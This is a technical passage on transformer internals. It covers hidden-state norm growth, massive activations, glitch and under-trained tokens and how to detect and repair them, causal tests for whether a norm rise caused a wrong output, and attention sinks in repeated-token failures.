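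These outlier dimensions differ from the massive activations at the first token, most of which the step-down blocks cancel before the model computes its output. If a model produces a rare token while one last-layer coordinate is unusually large, that coordinate is a doubtful explanation, because it may well have been making common tokens more likely. An unusually small coordinate would be a better explanation, for example if a compression method had clipped large values.

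Unread growth weakens every difference between logits, including this preference for common tokens. In a model with a final RMSNorm, extreme unread growth makes all tokens nearly equally probable, so a token seen once in ten million becomes about as likely as "the". In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies, with a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and distance from those frequencies. A model that is merely unsure should therefore lean toward common tokens instead. Comparing a suspicious prediction with token frequencies may help distinguish the two cases, although nobody appears to have tested this on real anomalies.

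### An early component that drowns later writes

The scale invariance holds only for the last hidden state. Multiplying the residual stream by four in the middle of the model changes the output, because the next block still adds a vector of the same length as before.

If the early part of the stream has norm *E* and the later writes together have norm *L* at right angles to it, the later writes make up this share of the squared norm:

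$$\frac{L^2}{E^2+L^2}$$

If later layers add a vector of norm 50 orthogonal to the early part of the hidden state, that vector makes up 20 percent of the squared norm when the early part has norm 100, but only 1.5 percent when the early part has norm 400. Logits scale with the norm rather than its square, so they fall less steeply than this share. The later layers' contribution to the normalized vector shrinks by a factor of about 3.6, so a 15-logit lead that came entirely from them would fall to about 4.2.

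If the early part barely affects the logits through the unembedding, the probabilities flatten as in the table above and the top token stays first. Otherwise, the order can change. Suppose the later writes put token *a* 15 logits ahead of token *b* and the early part puts *b* 5 ahead, so *a* leads by 10. After the early part grows from 100 to 400, the later writes put *a* only 4.2 ahead, while the early part puts *b* 5.5 ahead. Token *b* now leads by about 1.4, so even greedy decoding picks a different token.

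The example optimistically keeps the later writes fixed. In a real model, the oversized component also dominates the input to every later block, so those blocks may write something different or less useful. However, later writes grow steadily in models such as GPT-2 XL, which normally prevents old content from dominating in this way.

The large component can have this effect only at the position where the model is predicting the next token. The best-known spikes are at the first token, whose final-layer hidden state predicts only the second token. Later predictions come from the hidden states at later positions, which receive information from the first token only through attention. Attention uses a normalized vector, and the spike already makes up almost all of it, so doubling the spike hardly changes what the other positions receive. An uncancelled spike at the first position is therefore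 weak evidence about what caused an odd word 200 tokens later. A large leftover component at the position just before the odd word would be much stronger evidence.

### Which tokens a displaced state favours

If the last hidden state points in an unusual direction, tokens with long unembedding columns are more likely to get very high logits. For a normalized state in a random direction, a token's logit averages zero and has a standard deviation equal to the norm of its column (including the gain). If two tokens have columns of norm 3 and 4, the chance of a logit above 12 is about 1 in 32,000 for the first and about 1 in 740 for the second, or roughly 43 times as high.

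In GPT-2 Small, the long columns of the unembedding matrix tend to belong to improbable tokens. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared each column's norm with the fixed logit that the final LayerNorm's bias gives the token. Longer columns went with more negative fixed logits, and many of the longest belonged to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, though some glitch tokens had short columns. The relation between norm and fixed logit was only slightly weaker after they subtracted the average column from each one, which is a useful check because the average column shifts all logits equally and so cannot affect the probabilities.

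This makes it plausible that a random displacement would favour rare tokens, but Yamagiwa and colleagues analysed only the weights and did not displace any hidden states. In GPT-2, the negative fixed logits also lower the total logits of the same rare tokens, and they keep their full size when unread growth shrinks the rest of each logit. Llama has no fixed logits because its final RMSNorm has no bias. A real fault is also unlikely to push the state in a random direction, and some tokens can never have the highest logit, as the next section explains.

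Xu displaced hidden states in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. After 128 tokens of web text, Xu took the last hidden state's component along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu also made random changes of the same length. Xu kept the normalization's denominator fixed so that the results would show only the direct effect on the logits.

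The changes along the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. They replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48 percent of texts, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes. Xu explains this with a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely next tokens. If "cup" leads by 0.1 logits, a shift of 0.2 in favor of "glass" reverses the prediction, whereas moving a thousand implausible tokens by several logits may have no noticeable effect. The smallest directions contain a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them.

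The most likely symptom of such a displacement is therefore a different plausible word, rather than a garbled one. Between 85 and 99 percent of the extra change in probability was a shift either between the two leading tokens or between that pair and all other tokens. However, in eight of the ten models, when the top token lost its place, the second-ranked token replaced it less often than after random changes.

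Entropy neurons write into the smallest directions and have little direct effect on the logits. This seems to conflict with Xu's result, but Xu counts more directions as small than Stolfo and colleagues did. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues used only the last 12 of 768 directions, where the singular values are close to zero. Xu's 5 percent includes many directions that have a weak but noticeable direct effect on the logits, with squared singular values that average 31 to 41 percent of the overall mean. When Xu excluded the two or three directions with almost no direct effect in the Qwen models, the change in probabilities rose from about four times to about eight times that of random changes. Showing that growth in a direction is harmless therefore requires measuring the probabilities as well as the singular value.

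The effect also depends on how confident the prediction is. At a temperature of 0.5, changes along the smallest directions altered the probabilities 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did. At a temperature of 8, the ratio was 0.09 to 0.30. Unread growth flattens the prediction as a higher temperature does, so the strongly read directions should then have more influence on which tokens gain probability.

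According to Xu, a 2025 study by Joshi and colleagues found that task accuracy barely changed after they removed the smallest 5 to 15 percent of singular values. Accuracy can miss the damage because many changed predictions do not change the final answer. In Xu's experiments, the worst-affected tenth of texts accounted for most of the extra loss, and the median text's extra loss was close to zero. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark and still choose the wrong word on a small share of prompts.

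## Rare and under-trained tokens as inputs and as outputs

Training usually makes glitch tokens harder for a model to output than other tokens. Otherwise, they would be the obvious candidates if a displaced hidden state favours rare tokens, since many of them hardly ever appeared in training. Strange responses to prompts that contain glitch tokens are evidence about how a model processes them as inputs, but not about how easily it outputs them.

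### How a vocabulary gets tokens that the model never learns

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a single new token. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text can therefore become a token even if the model's training text hardly contains it.

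The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with the leading space) is a Reddit username. This user and several others whose names became tokens belonged to a forum where people count upward, one number per comment, and the most active members posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The likely explanation is that the text used to build the tokenizer included these comments but the model's training text left most of them out.

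*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 to their sources, using the tokenizer data that the model's developers published. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Several Swiss German tokens came from one file of solutions to a word game. Merging also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. The GPT-2 tokenizer has a token for " TheNitromeFan" and another for " TheNitrome", which rarely occurs on its own.

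Models that share a tokenizer can have different under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build it. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. They also confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use the GPT-2 tokenizer. Glitch tokens found in one model are therefore only candidates in another.

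### What happened when these tokens appeared in prompts

Reports from early 2023 describe attempts to make GPT-3 repeat these tokens at temperature 0. Some replies were evasive ("I can't hear you"), some were insults, and some spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter. Others substituted a different word, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". A screening of all 50,257 vocabulary entries found 374 that the models had trouble repeating. The researchers classed 133 of these as truly odd. Many of the other 241 were word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics".

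Most of the replies used common words, so the rare token appeared only in the prompt. ChatGPT sometimes replaced it with a word that fit the context. When someone asked it to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "person" instead of "Mechdragon". That would make sense if the model got almost no information from the token itself.

Some prompts gave different replies when repeated, even at temperature 0. The researchers guessed that several tokens had nearly equal logits, so that rounding errors could change which one ranked highest.

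ChatGPT stopped showing much of this behaviour within weeks, but similar failures occur in later models. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight model with 685 billion parameters. When asked to repeat "Azalera", the model answered "saysay".

### Why training makes them hard to write

Let $x$ be the last hidden state after the final normalization, $w_v$ the unembedding column of token *v*, and $p_v$ the token's predicted probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the column is

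$$\nabla_{w_v}\mathcal{L}=(p_v-y_v)\,x$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if *v* is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, $y_v$ is always 0, so plain gradient descent moves its column a little further against $x$ at every step. Hidden states have an average direction in common, and the columns of all such tokens therefore drift the same way, against that average.

Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that the model learns a constant vector in the residual stream that gives all the under-trained tokens very negative logits. If it is right, these tokens are improbable only as long as the hidden state keeps that component.

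A token can also be hard to write because of where its column lies relative to the others. Suppose a column is a weighted average of other columns, which places it inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits:

$$w_0=\sum_i a_i w_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_0\cdot x=\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)\le\max_i\,(w_i\cdot x)$$

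with weights $a_i$ that are non-negative and sum to one. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so greedy decoding never picks this token (except possibly in an exact tie), however long or disordered the hidden state is. For example, (0.5, 0.5) lies inside the triangle with corners (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3). A state of (1, 1) gives the corners logits of 3, 3 and −6, and the inner token a logit of 1.

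Sampling can still produce the inner token. Its probability is at most the weighted average of the others' probabilities, $\sum_i a_i p_i$, but in a nearly flat distribution this bound is about the same as any other token's probability. The argument fails if the model adds a separate learned bias to each token's logit, because a large enough bias can give an inner token the highest logit.

### Three million random states

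A 2023 experiment searched GPT-J's embeddings for tokens in this position. It drew 3 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and recorded which of the 50,257 embeddings had the largest dot product with each direction. This is equivalent to greedy decoding from a random hidden state if the embeddings also serve as the unembedding.

In total, 510 tokens (1 percent of the vocabulary) never came first. Among the 133 known odd tokens, 85 (64 percent) never did, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". Chance cannot explain these zeros, because in a control run with random embeddings every token came first between 16 and 146 times, with an average of 60.

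However, a token that never won may still be outside the hull and win only in a narrow range of directions. Zero wins in 3 million draws shows only that its chance per draw is probably below one in a million. Among the first 93 vocabulary entries, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never won. At least ten of these must be punctuation marks, since there are only 62 letters and digits. GPT-J routinely writes punctuation marks and digits, so a token can fail to win from random states and still be easy to write from real ones. The 48 odd tokens that won at least once cannot be inside the hull.

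A more basic problem is that GPT-J, unlike GPT-2, has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, as well as a bias for each token. If the vectors came from GPT-J's input matrix, as their description suggests, the experiment shows how the embeddings are arranged but does not directly show what GPT-J can write.

Another test used GPT-2 Small and looked for tokens whose own column gives a higher logit to some other token. This happens when

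$$w_a\cdot w_b>\|w_a\|^2$$

for example with columns $w_a$ = (1, 0) and $w_b$ = (2, 1). A hidden state that points exactly along $w_a$ gives token *a* a logit of 1 and token *b* a logit of 2. Many of the tokens that turned up resembled the known glitch tokens. But this condition is weaker than lying inside the hull, since the state (1, −2) gives *a* a logit of 1 and *b* a logit of 0. The person who ran the test also predicted which word GPT-2 Small would write in place of these tokens. The model did fail to write the tokens, but the predicted word did not appear either.

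### Would a disordered state produce glitch tokens?

In a model with the geometry that the GPT-J experiment found, most glitch tokens should be less likely than other tokens to rank first after a random disturbance. Flattening the distribution would not produce them often either. Even if all 50,257 tokens were equally probable, sampling would produce one of the 133 odd tokens only about once in 380 draws.

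In GPT-J the odd tokens lie close to the average of all embeddings, but the 2023 reports found them unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. This distance could result from GPT-2 XL using one matrix for both input and output, because the updates that make a token unlikely as an output then also move its input embedding. Some glitch tokens in GPT-2 Small also have unusually long unembedding columns, so a random disturbance could favour them as outputs.

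If Land and Bartolo's hypothesis is right, a fault could promote under-trained tokens by removing or reversing the constant component. For example, if that component normally contributes −12 to the logit of every under-trained token, removing it would raise all of these logits by 12 and reversing it would raise them by 24, which might be enough to put one of them first. None of these studies tested this on a real anomaly, but anyone with access to the weights can look for it. If the logits of many under-trained tokens rise together relative to those of ordinary rare tokens just before the odd word, the constant component has probably changed.

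Weak evidence suggests that these tokens have short columns in some newer models. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) scored each token by summing the absolute values of its column's coordinates along the singular directions of the unembedding, which gives a score closely related to the column's length. The lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS-120B included reserved entries with no text and fragments of Chinese lottery advertisements. A token with a very short column has a logit near zero for any hidden state, so it cannot have the highest logit when another token's logit is clearly positive. But Miyashita did not measure how many of the low-scoring tokens misbehave.

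Checking the token IDs of the output shows whether a model has produced a glitch token. Garbled output is not by itself a sign of one, and neither is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", because a model can spell it out from several ordinary tokens.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

On the input side, what happens to an under-trained token depends on whether the model has separate matrices. If it does, a token's embedding gets no gradient from a training step unless the token appears in that step's text. Weight decay may still shrink it. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, an embedding $e_0$ that never appears becomes, after *T* steps,

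$$e_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T e_0\approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\,e_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, an embedding that receives no gradient shrinks to 5 percent of its initial length after 100,000 steps and to less than a millionth after 500,000. Under-trained tokens in a model whose embeddings are subject to weight decay therefore have unusually short embeddings.

Whether embedding norms can identify under-trained tokens depends on the training code. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay applies only to weights that the model used in the current step, so the embedding norms of unseen tokens stay low but do not approach zero. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay to embeddings, so their norms are not a usable indicator.

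For models that use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo instead average the vectors of known unused tokens and rank all other tokens by their cosine distance from that average. This works because the vectors of tokens that are never the correct next token drift in the same direction during training.

Neither ranking has a natural cutoff, so they tested the top 2 percent of each model's candidates with prompts designed to make the model repeat a string. They counted a token as confirmed if its output probability stayed below 1 percent in all of these prompts. The table gives some of their results.

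| Model | Vocabulary | Shared matrix | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | No | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | No | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 5,117 | 800 |

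OLMo offers the best check on the method because its developers could supply each token's count in the training text. The indicators followed these counts across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191, only slightly more than they had found in the top 2 percent.

The repetition test measures whether a model can write a token, which doesn't always indicate how well the model reads it. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a token that marks the start of a text. The weights show that the model saw this token often in training, but its highest probability of producing it was about one in a hundred million. This makes sense because the token always appears in the input and is never the correct output.

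### How many glitch tokens a model has

Counts of glitch tokens vary greatly with the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*GlitchProber*, 2024) counted 6,425 in the chat version of the same model, a fifth of its vocabulary. They asked the model once to repeat each token and classed every inexact answer as a failure. Fan and colleagues counted 4,743 using a similar test, after removing tokens that ordinary text cannot produce.

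Training differences between the base and chat versions are unlikely to explain such a gap. The model probably saw most of the 6,425 tokens often enough but had trouble repeating them in isolation, as with "ysics". The internal measurements below therefore compare tokens that fail this loose test with tokens that pass it, rather than under-trained tokens with common ones.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter rule, counting a token as a glitch token only if it failed with three different prompts. It searched for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, measured by entropy. Across ten models, an average of 980 of the first 2,000 tokens it proposed were glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method. Its advantage was largest in Llama 2 7B chat, where it found 532 against 186, but Land and Bartolo's method found slightly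 more in Qwen2.5 7B.

In all ten models, the average entropy was higher for glitch tokens than for normal ones. This could be because the model cannot identify the token it has to repeat, which should raise entropy whether or not the norm grows. It could also be because the last hidden state is longer and has more of its length in unread directions. Wu and colleagues did not measure the norm, so their result cannot separate the two explanations.

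### What happens inside the model

Zhang and colleagues compared internal activations in Llama 2 7B chat between prompts with their 6,425 glitch tokens and prompts with as many normal tokens. They recorded the attention weights and two sets of values in each feed-forward block: the gate values after the activation function and the values that multiply them. At each layer, they measured the difference between the two groups by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values in one distribution must move to match the other.

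Normal and glitch tokens differed most in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Feed-forward values formed a compact cluster for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens. Attention weights also differed, though the pattern varied by model. In Qwen 7B, they were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and mostly above 0.8 for glitch tokens, while in Mistral 7B they were around 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

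Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison for separate components of Mistral 7B. The distance was again larger in later layers, and much larger in the feed-forward values than in the output of the attention blocks. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks amplify the difference between glitch and normal tokens.

That conclusion should be checked for scale effects, because doubling every activation also doubles the Wasserstein distance without making the two groups easier to tell apart. Later layers and feed-forward blocks may show larger distances only because their activations are larger. Dividing each distance by the spread of the normal group would remove this effect. The late differences could also be a consequence of the failure, since the last layers prepare the next word and the two groups get different answers.

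### Repairing the response

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the activations. They looked for feed-forward neurons that are active for more than 99 percent of normal tokens and others that are inactive for all normal tokens. When a prompt contained a glitch token, they increased the first group's activations and reduced the second group's in selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2). The model then repeated about half of the glitch tokens correctly.

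Fan and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices beside the feed-forward weights. The added matrices increase the parameter count by less than 0.1 percent and are active only when the prompt contains a token from a stored list.

| Model | Repaired by Zhang and colleagues | Repaired by Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 62.6% | 88.8% |
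| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 37.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 7B chat | 48.1% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 48.8% | 69.4% |
| Yi 6B chat | 53.3% | 92.7% |
| Average | 50.1% | 86.9% |

The two columns can't be compared directly because the studies used different lists of glitch tokens. Fan and colleagues also trained on the tokens they later tested and describe no held-out set. Their high rates show that a small addition can learn the correct answers for a known list, but they don't show that it restores whatever the model lacks for glitch tokens in general. The same method repaired 95.1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 98.4 percent in Qwen3 8B.

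The two repairs show that changing feed-forward activations can correct the answer without changing the embedding. They do not show where the fault begins, because a correction in layer 20 can compensate for an embedding that carried no information.

### Do these tokens have unusual residual norms?

None of these studies reports the residual norm by layer for under-trained tokens and matched common ones. Those norms can't be inferred from the under-trained tokens' short embeddings, because the initial difference can mostly disappear in the first layer. Suppose an under-trained token has an embedding of norm 0.01, a common one has an embedding of norm 1, and the first attention block adds a vector of norm 1 at right angles to each. The norms are then 1.00 and 1.41, so a hundredfold difference has shrunk to a factor of 1.4.

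In that example, the under-trained token starts with a norm so small that the constant $\varepsilon$ in RMSNorm matters. At a width of 4,096 and with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, normalization brings the token's vector to only about 15 percent of the usual length. The first block therefore receives a weak signal in a direction that the model never learned to interpret. After that, most of the content of the residual stream at that position comes from the context, which would be consistent with ChatGPT replacing "Mechdragon" with "person".

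A useful experiment would compare different tokens at the same position in the same prompt. This should not be the first position, where even random embeddings can acquire very large norms. The tokens should be inserted by ID, because the tokenizer may split a pasted string into other tokens. OLMo v1.7 7B would be a good model for this, since it has enough confirmed under-trained tokens and known training counts.

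Each under-trained token needs to be compared with a common token of the same type and script, with a similar number of characters, and with a leading space only if the under-trained token has one. Otherwise a difference between a username and an English word could look like an effect of rarity. A third group of rare but adequately trained tokens would show whether any effect increases gradually as tokens get rarer. Scaling the common token's embedding down to the norm of the under-trained one and rerunning the prompt would separate the effect of the embedding's norm from that of its direction.

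For each pair, one would record the ratio of the two norms at every layer, both in the slot and at the last position, where the model predicts the reply. A ratio that starts far below 1 and returns to 1 within a few layers would mean that the short embedding has no lasting effect on the norm. If the ratio at the last position were well above 1 in the late layers, and only for under-trained tokens, norm growth would be a plausible cause of the strange replies.

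## How to test whether a norm rise caused a wrong output

Even if a norm rise appears only on prompts that a model gets wrong, something else about those prompts could cause both the rise and the error. To test whether the rise caused the error, one has to change the norm and see whether the output changes. Such experiments have linked one failure, the breakdown of long repetitions, fairly firmly to a norm rise. In most other experiments, the model was working normally, and removing the large norm caused the errors.

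### Four tests in order

The first test needs no change to the model and rules out many candidates, so it should come first.

1. Does the rise come before the error?
2. Does removing the rise bring back the right output?
3. Does inducing the same rise on an ordinary prompt produce the same error?
4. Do changes of equal size in other directions leave the output alone?

All four tests should measure the probability of the wrong token, or the gap between its logit and the right token's. A single sampled text is a poor measure because two samples from the same prompt have identical hidden states until their texts differ, so the norm cannot explain why only one went wrong.

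In the second test, an intervention that damages the model badly enough will remove the wrong token along with the model's correct outputs. The test therefore succeeds only if the right output returns and the model still handles other prompts normally.

In the fourth test, two changes are equal in size if they move the vector equally far. Suppose a vector has a norm of 1,000 and its spike component has a length of 999. Removing the spike moves the vector by 999 and leaves a norm of about 45. As a control, adding a random vector of length 999 to the original moves it just as far but raises the norm to about 1,414. A second control can keep the norm at 1,000 by replacing the spike with a component of the same length in a random direction. The first control tests whether any change of that size would affect the output, and the second tests whether the spike's direction matters or only its length.

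Many published controls are much weaker than this. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations by setting them to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of coordinates of about median size. The median is 0.2, so zeroing four such coordinates moves the vector by only 0.4, while zeroing the largest massive activation can move it by more than 2,600. Mao and colleagues used a better control, comparing coordinate 894 with other coordinates set to the same large value.

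### Timing, and the order of spikes and sinks

If the odd word is token 201, the model chose it at position 200, so a large norm at position 201 cannot be the cause. A rare token may have an unusual norm of its own once it is part of the text, and that norm is easy to mistake for the cause.

The rise must also occur no later than the layer where the wrong token becomes the top prediction. Applying the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer gives a rough estimate of where that happens. If the wrong token is already the top prediction at layer 15 and the norm rises at layer 25, the rise did not make it the top prediction.

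A norm rise before a wrong output is weak evidence that the rise caused the error if the same rise always happens. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's norm jumps in layer 2 on practically every prompt, whether the model answers correctly or not. The test therefore needs to compare the failed prompt with a matched prompt that the model handles correctly.

Timing can still rule out some explanations. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, used it to rule out the theory that massive activations are a temporary overshoot of the attention computation. Li compared the layer where the first token's largest coordinate jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The spike came two layers earlier than the jump in attention in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia-410m and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B. Shi and colleagues also found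 attention sinks in the layers after the spike begins. This is the order within one run of a trained model. During training, sinks may contribute to spikes instead, as the account of spikes as a brake on gradients suggests.

Only an intervention can show that the spike produces the sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed only what the feed-forward block in the first layer of Llama 3 8B writes to the first token. No sink formed at any depth. The hidden states also stayed more varied, with an entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of 0.02. Models that develop massive activations in more than one stage, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, may need several such removals.

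However, the size of the spike does not reliably indicate the strength of the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares small models trained with different designs. A gate on attention lowered the average largest hidden value from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to the sink fell by only 17 percent, which was within the variation between random seeds. Another design lowered the largest value from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention at the sink rose from 0.183 to 0.202. Testing whether a large norm caused an error by attracting attention therefore requires measuring the attention as well as the norm.

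### What each intervention can show

There are four common ways to change a norm. In the table, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron *j*, $a_j^0$ its replacement value, $w_j$ the vector the neuron writes, *s* a direction of length 1, and *c* a constant.

| Intervention | New value | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | $\alpha h$ | Length, with direction unchanged |
| Neuron ablation | $h-(a_j-a_j^0)\,w_j$ | One source of the rise |
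| Projection | $h-(h\cdot s)\,s$ | One direction, whatever wrote it |
| Clamping | $h_k=c$ | One coordinate |

Rescaling the residual vector leaves the input to the next block almost unchanged, because normalization removes the scale factor. It does change the relative size of what later layers add, so it can test whether a long vector is making those additions too small to matter. Rescaling the last hidden state before a final RMSNorm should leave the probabilities unchanged, which makes it a useful check that the code changes the right vector. If a model has a late step-down block that cancels a spike by subtracting a nearly fixed amount, halving the spike in the middle of the model leaves a large remainder of the opposite sign after that block.

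Neuron ablation is the most specific of the four methods if the rise has already been traced to a few neurons. If ablating them hardly lowers the norm, other neurons may be writing in the same direction. Projecting out that direction removes the contribution of every source at once, but it also alters ordinary tokens that have a small component along it. Clamping is convenient for massive activations because they occupy fixed coordinates, but those coordinates can also carry ordinary content at other token positions.

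The replacement value matters as much as the method. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite on all three text collections. In the 13B model, it rose to between 4,759 and 5,729. When they set the activations to their average values instead, perplexity and accuracy barely changed, so the models depend on the massive activations being present but not on their small variations from text to text.

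*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses the same two interventions, setting the activations to zero or to their average, but calls them detrimental if zeroing them raises perplexity. This is backwards, because a rise shows that the model was using them. For diagnosing an odd output, replacing a spike with its average value is usually more useful than setting it to zero. If the error remains, an unusually large spike at that position was not the cause.

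### Repeated tokens, the best-documented case

When a model has to repeat one word many times, it may stop and write something unrelated. Yona and colleagues traced this failure from the first attention layer to the output. They first looked at the middle layers of LLaMA-2 and found that repeated tokens received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. As the number of repetitions grew, the norm of the repeated token also rose toward that of the beginning-of-sequence token.

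Feed-forward neurons were ranked by the norm of each neuron's output at the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The top-ranked neurons were then set to zero, and those whose removal clearly lowered the norms of repeated tokens were identified as the source of the rise. Removing them also lowered the norm of the BOS token, so the same neurons produce both rises.

These neurons respond to repeated tokens because of how the first attention layer identifies a first token. In LLaMA-2, that layer's heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, and the result marks it as first. Marked and unmarked vectors differ so much that a single neuron in the first feed-forward block separates them perfectly.

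In a long run of one token, the other tokens are mostly copies of the current one. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector again, whatever the weights, so the attention block's output looks as if the token had attended only to itself. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a fixed beginning of *k* tokens followed by *n* repetitions of another token. As *n* grows, the vector at the last repetition converges to the vector that the model would compute if that token were the entire text. After one attention block, the distance between the two is at most

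$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where *r* is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ limits how unequal the attention weights can be. The bound comes from the shrinking share of attention that goes to the beginning. If all positions received equal attention, ten beginning tokens would have half of it after ten repetitions but only 1 percent after a thousand.

The theorem holds in the limit and does not give the number of repetitions a particular model needs. To check convergence, the researchers gave LLaMA-2 a short prefix followed by 500 repetitions of a word, and did this for four words. The first attention layer's output moved clearly toward its output for the word alone.

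The table gives the number of repetitions that induced a sink in four models, with layers and neurons counted from 0.

| Model | Repetitions | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Mao and colleagues later found the same two LLaMA-2 neurons by examining the weights. The counts describe when the sink appears, which may not be when the output goes wrong.

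### Does the rise cause the failure?

The convergence theorem offers a simpler explanation for the unrelated text. If the last vector in a long repetition is nearly the same as for a one-word text, the model should continue as if the text had just begun, whether or not the norm is large. We can therefore call the norm a cause only if lowering it, with nothing else changed, gets the model back on task.

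Yona and colleagues tested this by patching the neuron that creates the sink. The patch leaves the neuron unchanged at the first position, stores its activity at the second, and uses the stored value at every later position, including those the model generates. Repeated tokens then can't trigger the neuron, but the first token keeps its spike. The patch acts after the first attention layer, so that layer still fails to distinguish the repeated tokens from a first token.

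In Yona and colleagues' examples, the original LLaMA-1 drifted into unrelated passages, while the patched model stayed with the repeated word or closely related ones. This favours the neuron as the cause over the simpler explanation. However, Yona and colleagues give only individual examples, without a success rate, and do not report patching other neurons with similarly large outputs as a control.

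The patch had small effects on unrelated benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That is reasonable for the LLaMA models, apart from the drop on TruthfulQA. In Mistral, however, all five scores fell, by 0.68 points on average, so the patch may slightly reduce its performance.

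Some words never produced the effect in LLaMA-2, however often they were repeated. The theorem covers every token, so these words may converge too slowly to produce the effect within the model's context window. The detailed behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2, although the other models had similar neurons. Yona and colleagues found that some sequences of non-identical tokens can produce the same sinks, but they did not measure how often these sequences make the output fail.

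Earlier work had found that repetition could make ChatGPT reveal training data. The LLaMA models' training data is not public, so Yona and colleagues looked at Pythia-12B, whose data is public, and found an output that closely paraphrased a web page in that data. A large norm may explain why the model stops repeating, but it does not explain why the next passage comes from a particular training document.

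### Inducing a spike at an ordinary position

Repetition changes the text as well as the norm. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, induced sinks in natural text by changing only the attention weights. In 100 passages of 64 tokens, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as a first token must. The table shows the share of attention heads for which position 16 became a sink, meaning it received more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

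| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
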